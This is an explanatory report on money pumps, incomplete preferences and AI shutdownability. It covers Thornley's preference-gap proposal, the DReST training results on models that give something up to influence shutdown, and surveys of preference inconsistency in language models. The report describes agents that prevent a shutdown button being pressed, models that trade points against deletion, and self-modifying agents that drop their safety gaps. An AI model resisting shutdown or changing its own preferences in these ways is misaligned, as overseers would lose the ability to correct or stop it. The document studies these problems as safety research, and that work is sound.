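*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a rule that considers both the options an agent has turned down and those still ahead. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). Strong Maximality first eliminates every option that the agent likes less than another. It then eliminates any option the agent likes exactly as much as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until no more options can be eliminated.

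The second step matters when preferences are not fully transitive. Suppose the agent prefers A-plus to A, is indifferent between A and D, and cannot rank D against A-plus. The Maximization Rule permits both A-plus and D. Strong Maximality eliminates A, and then eliminates D because it is just as bad as A.

Petersen extends this to sequences of choices. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

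- The plan is strongly maximal among the plans available now.
- No plan available earlier was more choiceworthy.

In the souring pump, the first condition rules out planning for A-minus at the start, and the second still rules it out after the agent has given up A. In the sweetening pump, the first condition rules out keeping A, because the agent prefers A-plus and some plan leads to it. In the four-offer pump, the first condition leaves only A and B, so the agent refuses to pay.

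| Rule | Possible results, souring | Possible results, sweetening |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at each offer | A, B or A-minus | A, B or A-plus |
| Wentworth's rule | A | A |
| Thornley's memory rule | A or B | A, B or A-plus |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A-plus |

The theorems assume that preferences are strongly acyclic, also called Suzumura consistent. If the agent likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next, and strictly prefers at least one of them to the next, the chain cannot return to its start. Bradley shows that this condition is necessary and sufficient for Strong Maximality always to permit something. It is weaker than transitivity, but it rules out every cycle in this report's running example. Petersen also assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed and that it values a plan involving chance by averaging over the possible outcomes. If its preferences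 have gaps, it prefers one plan to another only when it would do so under every way of filling them.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss and never even permit it to accept one or to forgo a sure gain. What the agent needs for this depends on how it plans:

- A myopic agent that uses ordinary Strong Maximality is safe from forcing pumps when chance plays no part, but it can still wander into a non-forcing one.
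- A naive planner that uses the dynamic rule avoids sure losses and forgone gains. If chance is involved, the proof also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- A backward-induction planner that uses the dynamic rule gets the same guarantee without that requirement. With ordinary Strong Maximality it does not, because it compares options only locally.

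The result is surprising for the naive planner, which reconsiders at every step and was easy to exploit when its preferences formed a cycle. When its preferences are incomplete instead and it remembers what it turned down, whatever it finds acceptable at the start remains acceptable later, and it never accepts anything it would have rejected at the start. This guarantee holds only for the decision tree the agent believes it is in. An agent that didn't anticipate an offer can still end up worse off than it needed to be, but so can one with complete preferences.

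### Whether the gaps close

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent has reason to remove the gaps in its preferences. Suppose the two friends are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will get one offer, either to swap mushroom for anchovy or to swap anchovy for pepperoni. With vetoes, they refuse both offers, and get mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they agree beforehand to accept both, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. Both friends gain, because pepperoni has replaced mushroom and the chance of anchovy is the same. If one offer is more common than the other, they can keep the chance of anchovy the same by agreeing to accept the more common offer only some of the time.

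After this agreement, they act as though they ranked the toppings pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences like these will tend to commit or change themselves until a single utility function describes what they do.

Thornley replies that the argument relies on an odd combination of a designer or contract that accounts for later trades and an agent that then trades myopically. A planner that looks ahead itself can make the improvement without completing its preferences. A planner that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality does so in this example, since the rule excludes the plan of refusing both offers.

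He adds that completing the preferences of a myopic agent does not always help. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of two decision trees. In one, choosing B gives it a later chance of A-plus. In the other, choosing A gives it a later chance of B-plus. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses the improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. A fixed preference for A or B therefore changes which gains the agent misses but not how often it misses one. Wentworth and Lorell's argument works only if some opportunities are more likely than others, which is usually the case in practice.

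Wentworth's second objection is that, under Petersen's rule, the agent picks one of the permitted plans at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. On this view, the gap in the agent's preferences still closes, but at the start instead of gradually.

Petersen answers that this confuses what an agent does with what it was permitted to do. A mule that cannot rank hay against water still has to walk towards one of them. If it heads for the hay, anyone watching can soon predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it may walk towards the water tomorrow. Likewise, an agent that picks B from A, A-plus and B may pick A-plus next time, even if someone adds B-plus to the options. No complete ranking allows both of these choices while always ruling out A.

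Unexpected offers are harder to handle. Suppose the agent gave up A for B, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers it A-minus. It has to refuse to avoid a loss, so it always does, although it has no preference between B and A-minus. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves limits on it. Trammelling never happens if the unexpected choices involve only options the agent already knew about. If new options appear, and both preference and comparability are transitive, all the options fall into classes, and the agent can rank options within a class but not across classes. Its choice among the best options of the different classes then always stays open.

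These replies show that the rule does not turn incomplete preferences into complete ones. They don't fully answer Wentworth, who is concerned with what the agent does in a single run. Once the agent has set out for B, it may work as hard to get there as an agent that wanted B all along. How much this matters depends on what purpose the gap in its preferences was meant to serve.

### Gaps and shutdown

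Designers might want preference gaps because an agent with a preference about how long it runs has a reason to interfere with attempts to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, press it itself or leave it alone. The agent plans by backward induction and doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. It reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably presses the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

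Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories, or courses of events, of the same length. Such an agent prefers five coins to four in a five-step trajectory, but has no preference between either of these and two coins in a two-step trajectory. The proposal relies on a gap rather than indifference because indifference would disappear as soon as someone made the longer trajectory slightly more rewarding, while a gap can survive such changes.

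A gap alone does not stop the agent from paying to change how long it runs, because the agent also has no preference between a short run and a long run minus the payment. Thornley's proposal adds principles for choice under uncertainty that, roughly, make the agent compare prospects one length at a time. Suppose the agent is equally likely to run for two steps and collect two coins, or for five steps and collect five. For one coin, it can raise the chance of the long run to 90%. An agent that maximises expected coins pays, because its average rises from 3.5 to 3.7. An agent that compares length by length refuses, because paying would leave it with one coin instead of two in the short run and four instead of five in the long run.

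Wentworth's objection matters most here. If an agent's plan settles how long it will run, and the agent then defends that plan, its inability to rank runs of different lengths doesn't help anyone trying to shut it down. In the sweetening pump, Petersen's rule tells the agent to give up A even though it may finish with B, which it can't rank against A. If A and B were runs of different lengths, following the rule could mean acting to change when shutdown happens. Petersen replies that the rule was never meant to ensure shutdown by itself, and that Thornley's other principles have to ensure it. He had not yet proved how the rule and those principles behave together.

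Thornley also concedes that an agent able to modify itself may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences that make it safe, and calls this a serious limitation. An agent usually has reason to protect its preferences, because with different ones it would make choices it now dislikes. But filling in a gap leads only to choices it doesn't object to.

### Training agents to have gaps

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) develops a training method for such agents and tests it in gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares. The agent collects coins and can lengthen its run by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. The reward function, DReST, gives the agent less reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. This encourages it to vary the length at random while collecting as many coins as it can within each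 run.

Two measures track the result. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

Neutrality = −(sum over lengths l of Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)).

When a run can have two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1 for neutrality, one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could expect to collect in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents learned to be both neutral and useful in the gridworlds.

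An agent that chooses at random between lengths could be indifferent between them. If it keeps choosing at random even when one length offers more coins, as a highly neutral agent does, that suggests a gap in its preferences.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents with deep neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The deep-learning agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with a more conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. The language models came close to the maximum.

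In the more informative test, the language models faced a situation unlike their training, where they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred.

| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

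The model almost never gives anything up to influence shutdown if it always chooses its most likely answer, but Qwen still does so about three times in ten if it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. Cullen and colleagues describe the results as early evidence, which seems right for models of this size.

Thorstad objects that neutrality substantially lowers an agent's performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long one. A neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 1.5 coins, while an agent that always picks the long run gets two. If the long run offers 100 coins, the neutral agent still picks it only half the time and averages 50.5. Both agents get a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness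 in the ordinary sense.

The agent has no preference between one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one, so this is not a forgone gain by its own preferences. The loss falls on whoever wanted the coins. Designers who want this gap in its preferences have to accept some loss of this kind, because an agent that reliably chose the longer run for the coins would have the preference they were trying to avoid.

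Neither measure shows whether an agent can avoid a money pump. An agent that chooses lengths perfectly at random could still swap a short run for a long one and then, in a later choice, swap the long run for a short one with fewer coins. To rule that out, it would also have to remember what it had turned down.

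## Measured inconsistency in people and language models, and what it costs

The planners described so far start from preferences that are already written down, but researchers who study real people and language models have to infer preferences from choices or answers. These are often inconsistent without forming a cycle. For instance, someone may rank the options in a consistent order but state margins between them that don't add up. Even an agent whose preferences form a cycle loses nothing unless someone makes it the right offers and its planner accepts them. Most of the evidence is of inconsistent answers, some is of cycles, and very little is of anyone losing money over a sequence of trades.

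### The money pump index

Economists often look for inconsistency in what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper, they infer that she prefers the one she bought. Her purchases form a cycle if she buys basket 1 when basket 2 is cheaper, and later buys basket 2 when basket 1 is cheaper. Cycles can also involve three or more baskets, and all such cycles violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

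Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011 to measure how serious such a cycle is. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, explains it using an imaginary arbitrageur who knows what the shopper will buy. At each purchase in the cycle, the arbitrageur sells her the basket she wants and buys the next basket in the cycle at the same prices. At the end, the arbitrageur has the same goods as at the start, plus a profit. The index is that profit as a share of what the shopper spent:

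(cost of the baskets she bought − cost of the next baskets at the same prices) / cost of the baskets she bought.

In Kader's example, a shopper buys each of three baskets once. The table gives the cost of every basket at each set of prices.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase (buys basket 1) | 11 | 8 | 15 |
| Second purchase (buys basket 2) | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Third purchase (buys basket 3) | 12 | 13 | 15 |

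At the first purchase, she could have saved 3 by buying basket 2, so she seems to prefer basket 1 to it. Basket 3 would have cost more than she spent, so this purchase does not show how she ranks it. Her purchases contain three cycles:

| Cycle | Arbitrageur's profit | Amount spent | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2, 2 over 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 over 3, 3 over 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 24 | 12.5% |
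| 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1 | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 | 35 | 20% |

Echenique and colleagues recommend summarising a shopper by the mean or median over all her cycles. Here the mean is about 19%.

The mean is hard to compute because the number of possible cycles grows quickly with the number of purchases. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that computing the exact mean is NP-hard, so researchers have often counted only short cycles. Kader instead puts the purchases in a random order and uses it to select a small set of cycles from which all the others can be constructed. For 25 purchases, the set has 576 cycles. Kader then estimates the true mean by averaging over many random orders, with weights that correct for some cycles appearing more often than others.

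Kader tried this on supermarket records for 396 households whose purchases broke the rule. The estimates took seconds to compute and were close to those from cycles of at most four purchases, so the earlier shortcut seems to have introduced little error.

### The total money pump

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, measure how much money an arbitrageur could extract from a shopper's whole purchase record, rather than from an average cycle. The arbitrageur still sells the shopper every basket she wants, but buys the same baskets in whatever order costs least. The total money pump is the difference between what the shopper paid and this lowest cost.

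In Kader's example, the cheapest order costs 28, with basket 2 bought at the first prices, basket 3 at the second and basket 1 at the third. The shopper paid 35, so the total money pump is 7, or 20% of her spending. Finding the cheapest order is much easier than averaging over every cycle. Lanier and colleagues prove that the total money pump equals another measure of inconsistency that Allen and Rehbeck had shown how to compute by linear programming.

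The total money pump can also be positive when there is no preference cycle. Suppose someone buys one litre of paint at $10, and a month later buys two litres at $20 each. These purchases reveal no cycle, because two litres would have cost more than she spent the first time. But buying two litres at the lower price and one at the higher would have cost $40 instead of $50, so the total money pump is $10. She may have had a bigger wall to paint the second time. Lanier and colleagues' measure is zero only if a single utility function explains all the purchases and money is always worth the same to the shopper, which is stricter than requiring no cycles.

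A shopper with consistent preferences can also appear exploitable if she acts on the wrong prices, such as those she remembers from last week. Lanier and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, researchers can recover her true preferences from such purchases. Her loss then comes from wrong information about prices, so repairing her preferences would not prevent it.

Lanier and colleagues prove that if prices and purchases follow a stable pattern, an arbitrageur only needs to know how often each set of prices and each basket occurs. In the long run, this arbitrageur makes as much per purchase as one who foresees every price and purchase.

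Neither measure records a loss that an arbitrageur caused. The shopper gets the baskets she chose and pays what she would have paid anyway, while the arbitrageur keeps a saving that she missed. A fair money pump also requires that she know the later prices in advance, and she did not. Her tastes may have changed between purchases, which both measures would count as inconsistency.

### When people lose money, and when competition protects them

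People sometimes make choices that form a cycle. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, summarise the research as showing that these cycles mostly involve options of nearly equal value. They cite a 2011 paper by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober as finding that serious violations of transitivity are rare once one allows for random variation in people's answers.

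Some inconsistencies depend on how one asks the question. Many people choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. Suppose someone prices the safer gamble at $4 and the riskier one at $5, but prefers the safer one. A trader can sell them the riskier gamble for $5, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $4. The person has then lost $1 and has no gamble.

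Chu and Chu ran trades of this kind against people in an experiment published in 1990, and the inconsistencies subsided after a few rounds. People lost real money, but the result suggests that they stop losing once they notice the pattern. In the standard theory, an agent's preferences stay fixed throughout the pump, whereas these people changed how they chose or priced the gambles. An agent with no memory of earlier trades could not learn in this way.

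Competition can limit losses even for people who don't learn. Laibson and Yariv studied a market in which people may have plans that conflict over time and may be wrong about how they will behave. A monopolist could exploit them, but in a competitive equilibrium nobody follows a sequence of trades that only reduces what they own. If one trader charges $25 for a swap that costs nothing to arrange, a rival can charge $24, and others can undercut that until almost no profit remains.

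That argument is probably less reassuring for an agent that has to deal with a single platform, or with a trader who alone knows its weaknesses. Competition also doesn't help the agent choose a sensible option. It could still go round the cycle, although each round would cost it little.

### Two ways to ask a language model for a price

Some software acts on a language model's estimate of how much a user would pay for something. Ford and colleagues tested whether a single set of values could account for a model's answers to two kinds of question: the most the user would pay for an item, and how much the price of the second of two offers would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

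For example, suppose flight X costs $300 and flight Y costs $320, and the model estimates the user would pay up to $400 for X and $450 for Y. The user would gain $100 from X and $130 from Y, so Y is better by $30. If the model also estimates that Y would have to be $10 cheaper to match X, its answers to the two kinds of question favour different flights.

Ford and colleagues wrote three descriptions of a user's preferences for each of flights, apartments and hotels, giving nine groups of questions. Six models answered 300 questions 15 times each. Ford and colleagues then found the values that best fit each model's average answers in each group. In all nine groups, five models departed from these values by more than chance would explain, and Qwen did so in four. The middle columns show the typical remaining error as a share of the listed prices, and the last column shows the number of comparisons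 in which the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Reversals, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

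Qwen has the largest error for hotels but fails the statistical test least often. Its answers probably vary more between calls, which makes a lasting inconsistency harder to detect. The hotel figures are also hard to compare with the others, because Ford and colleagues used only three hotel rooms, each at three prices, and the questions were structured differently.

The models were more consistent when they only compared offers. Ford and colleagues checked whether the stated difference between two offers equalled the sum of the differences from the first offer to a third and from the third to the second. The two figures often differed, but they clearly implied opposite preferences in at most four of 96 comparisons for any model. Such a mismatch does not mean that the preferences form a cycle.

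The reversals between the two kinds of question resemble the inconsistency in people's prices for gambles. If an agent bought items at the prices it gave in the first kind and swapped them according to its comparisons in the second, a trader could probably profit from it. Ford and colleagues did not test this. They asked every question in a fresh session, and no model bought or swapped anything. They also had no human answers for comparison, so the models may be no less consistent than the people they are supposed to represent.

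### Cycles in portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked directly for preference cycles. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by the mean and standard deviation of its return. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

Buchanan and Foster took sets of three portfolios where a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, or the reverse, and checked whether its choice between the first and third was consistent with that order. If it was not, the three choices formed a cycle, unless there was an exact tie. Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were consistent every time. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, at 85.7%. Buchanan and Foster's text gives the lowest score as 95.7%, which contradicts their own results for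 Haiku.

Cycles therefore seem to be rare in most of these models, but an exploiter needs only one. Ten options can be grouped into 120 different sets of three. If 1% of those sets formed cycles, there would be about one cycle on average, and an exploiter who could question the model freely might find it.

The models were much less consistent when the presentation of the options changed. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models picked the same label about 95% of the time or more. Buchanan and Foster regard this as harmless, since either choice gives the same portfolio. But an exploiter could offer an agent a slightly worse version of its current portfolio under the label it favours. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, but Buchanan and Foster averaged the choices for each pair over both orders to remove the effect of position. An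 agent in a real trade sees only one order, so this result doesn't show that it would refuse the worse version.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster score this from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change, and scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the odds of choosing one portfolio over the other changed by a factor of about 15. This gives whoever writes the list of options some control over a close choice, though it does not create a cycle either.

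Buchanan and Foster warn that a trader could exploit a cycle in an agent's preferences to take money from the person it acts for. Their experiment tested only separate, single choices, so it shows that some models have the preferences that make a money pump possible, but it does not show that any model would lose money to one.

### Noise or something more

If a model's answers are partly random, some inconsistency is bound to appear. A model that slightly prefers A to B will occasionally choose B, and its choices among three options can form a cycle by chance. To test whether this explains the inconsistencies, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares models' choices with those expected from a single ranking plus random noise. For every combination of model and dataset, the choices were less consistent than expected, and a single ranking plus noise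 would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time.

The test uses a demanding standard called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, a model that chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 75% of the time fails the test, because the last rate should be at least 80%. But its majority choices form no cycle, since it still usually chooses A over B, B over C and A over C.

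### Better versions that do worse

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested how a model's choices change when an option improves. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. Against the same unrelated statement, the model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

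Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the sequences had a rate that never fell from one version to the next. This share ranged from 10.1% for a base version of GLM-4.5, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. Yet when Ajayi and colleagues asked models to directly compare two versions of the same statement, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

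These failures can form a cycle, as when a model prefers the fifth version to the fourth, the fourth to an unrelated statement, and the unrelated statement to the fifth. But a single fall anywhere in the seven versions fails the whole sequence, even a fall from 90% to 85%, where the model would still usually choose both versions over the unrelated statement. About 40% of the sequences failed, which is therefore an upper limit on how many contain a cycle of this kind. The true figure could be much lower, since most of the sequences stayed close to a steady trend.

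Preferential gaps could also explain part of the pattern. An agent might rank all seven versions perfectly but be unable to rank any of them against an unrelated statement. If forced to choose, it might pick the statement over a better version but not over a worse one. Ajayi and colleagues point out that models usually chose the same option in nearly all 20 trials, which seems to count against this explanation. But they set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so a model might repeat an arbitrary choice even if it had no preference.

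More reasoning usually helped, but not always:

| Model | Sequences with no fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-size model both with and without reasoning, so size alone does not make a model consistent. Results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the average was 89% for statements about life and species and 39% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. If so, the models would resemble a group whose majority preferences are cyclic even though each member is consistent, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

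### Trade-offs about the model itself

In an earlier test, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (*Beyond Mimicry*, 2025) examined whether eight models would give up points in a game to avoid something bad happening to them. Each model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or less computing power. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time as a reward. The strength of the penalty or reward varied from 0 to 10, and each model played 50 times at each strength.

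Mikaelson and colleagues classed only five of the 48 combinations of model and game as showing a meaningful, coherent trade-off, and they found no trade-off in 26. They conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

The 26 are weak evidence of inconsistency, though. A model that takes the three points whatever the penalty may care only about points, which is a consistent preference. Claude 4.1 Opus, for example, did not change its choices in several of the games. The 22 combinations with unstable patterns are better evidence, because the model's choices shifted irregularly as the penalty or reward grew. Even so, some of those models responded strongly overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from one extreme to the other when the penalty was a restriction on its capabilities, but its response was classed as "weak" because the shift was irregular.

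This experiment did not test for preference cycles. A model that takes three points under a severe penalty but not under a mild one has behaved oddly, but an exploiter would need to know much more about its preferences to build a money pump.

### Evidence for a single ranking

Mazeika and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025. They had models choose between pairs drawn from 510 outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome so that the difference between two utilities predicted how often the model chose one outcome over the other. According to Ajayi and colleagues, the models' preferences were stable and transitive, and larger models were more coherent.

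Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this method with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting different policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

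A ranking can predict most choices even if the remaining ones form cycles. Ajayi and colleagues found both in the same data. For 95.1% of their statements, knowing which version of the statement the model saw significantly improved predictions of its choices, even though many of the sequences contained a fall. The GLM-4.5 base model had the lowest consistency score, but knowing the statement's version still helped predict its choices for 99% of the statements. The fitted ranking may be good enough for a developer who wants to know what a model will usually choose. It is less useful for someone worried about exploitation, because an exploiter can look for the few choices the ranking gets wrong.

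The studies also test different things. Mazeika and colleagues looked for a ranking within a fixed set of outcomes, whereas Ajayi and colleagues changed the outcomes in ways that should have had a predictable effect. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, so Ajayi and colleagues' results don't refute the finding that models have broad, stable preferences. They do cast doubt on the claim that a larger model will have more consistent ones.

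### Preferences that don't act as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three language models judged which piece of work was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

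The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. Zhou and Ackerman found no clear improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. When told directly to make a strong effort, the models produced clearly better work in 25 of the 28, and that work won 76.8% of the comparisons, so the judges could detect an improvement when there was one.

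Other changes to the prompt had smaller effects. Work from models called "world-class" won 61.2% of comparisons with work from models called "skilled". When the prompt promised to fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done when nothing was promised. The quality of the models' work therefore changed with some consequences, but not with the differences within their own rankings.

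This weakens the inference from a model's stated preferences to its behavior in a different setting, whether those preferences are cyclic or consistent. It does not show that cyclic preferences are harmless, because a money pump only requires an agent to accept one offer over another, not to work harder for what it prefers. Accepting an offer is much closer to the forced choices that reveal the preferences.

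### Whether a model would remove its own cycles

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) reports an experiment that used preference cycles to study whether a model would change its preferences after examining them. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues were concerned that a model might behave well only while it did not examine its goals. A more capable model might be better at stopping to reconsider its plans, and might then abandon the goals its developers had given it.

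Lucassen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for what they call reflective pressure towards stable preferences. They report that preference instability, a tendency to revise one's preferences after examining them, increased with scale and capability. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now old.

The 2026 studies give only indirect evidence on this. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made most models' choices more consistent, and that larger models were not always more consistent than smaller ones. But they did not show the models their own inconsistencies or ask them to choose which preference to give up. Reasoning could make a model's choices more consistent even if the model would not choose to change anything about itself. A model could also identify a cycle in its preferences and choose to keep it.

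### The missing trading experiment

None of these studies gave a language model a sequence of offers and measured its losses, and published experiments like that on AI agents are hard to find. Answers from separate sessions can reveal a preference cycle, but not how a model would plan if it knew all the offers in advance. It might pay in the standard pump, as a myopic planner does, or in the upfront pump, as a backward-induction planner does.

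A direct test could start with three portfolios over which a model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku has cyclic preferences. The experimenter would find a payment small enough to leave those preferences unchanged, then describe every offer before the first choice and run both pumps. Each offer would need to appear with its options in both orders, because otherwise a model that favours one label could lose money without following its preferences. Running the pumps several times in one conversation, and again in fresh sessions, would show whether the model learns to stop paying, as the people in Chu and Chu's experiment did.
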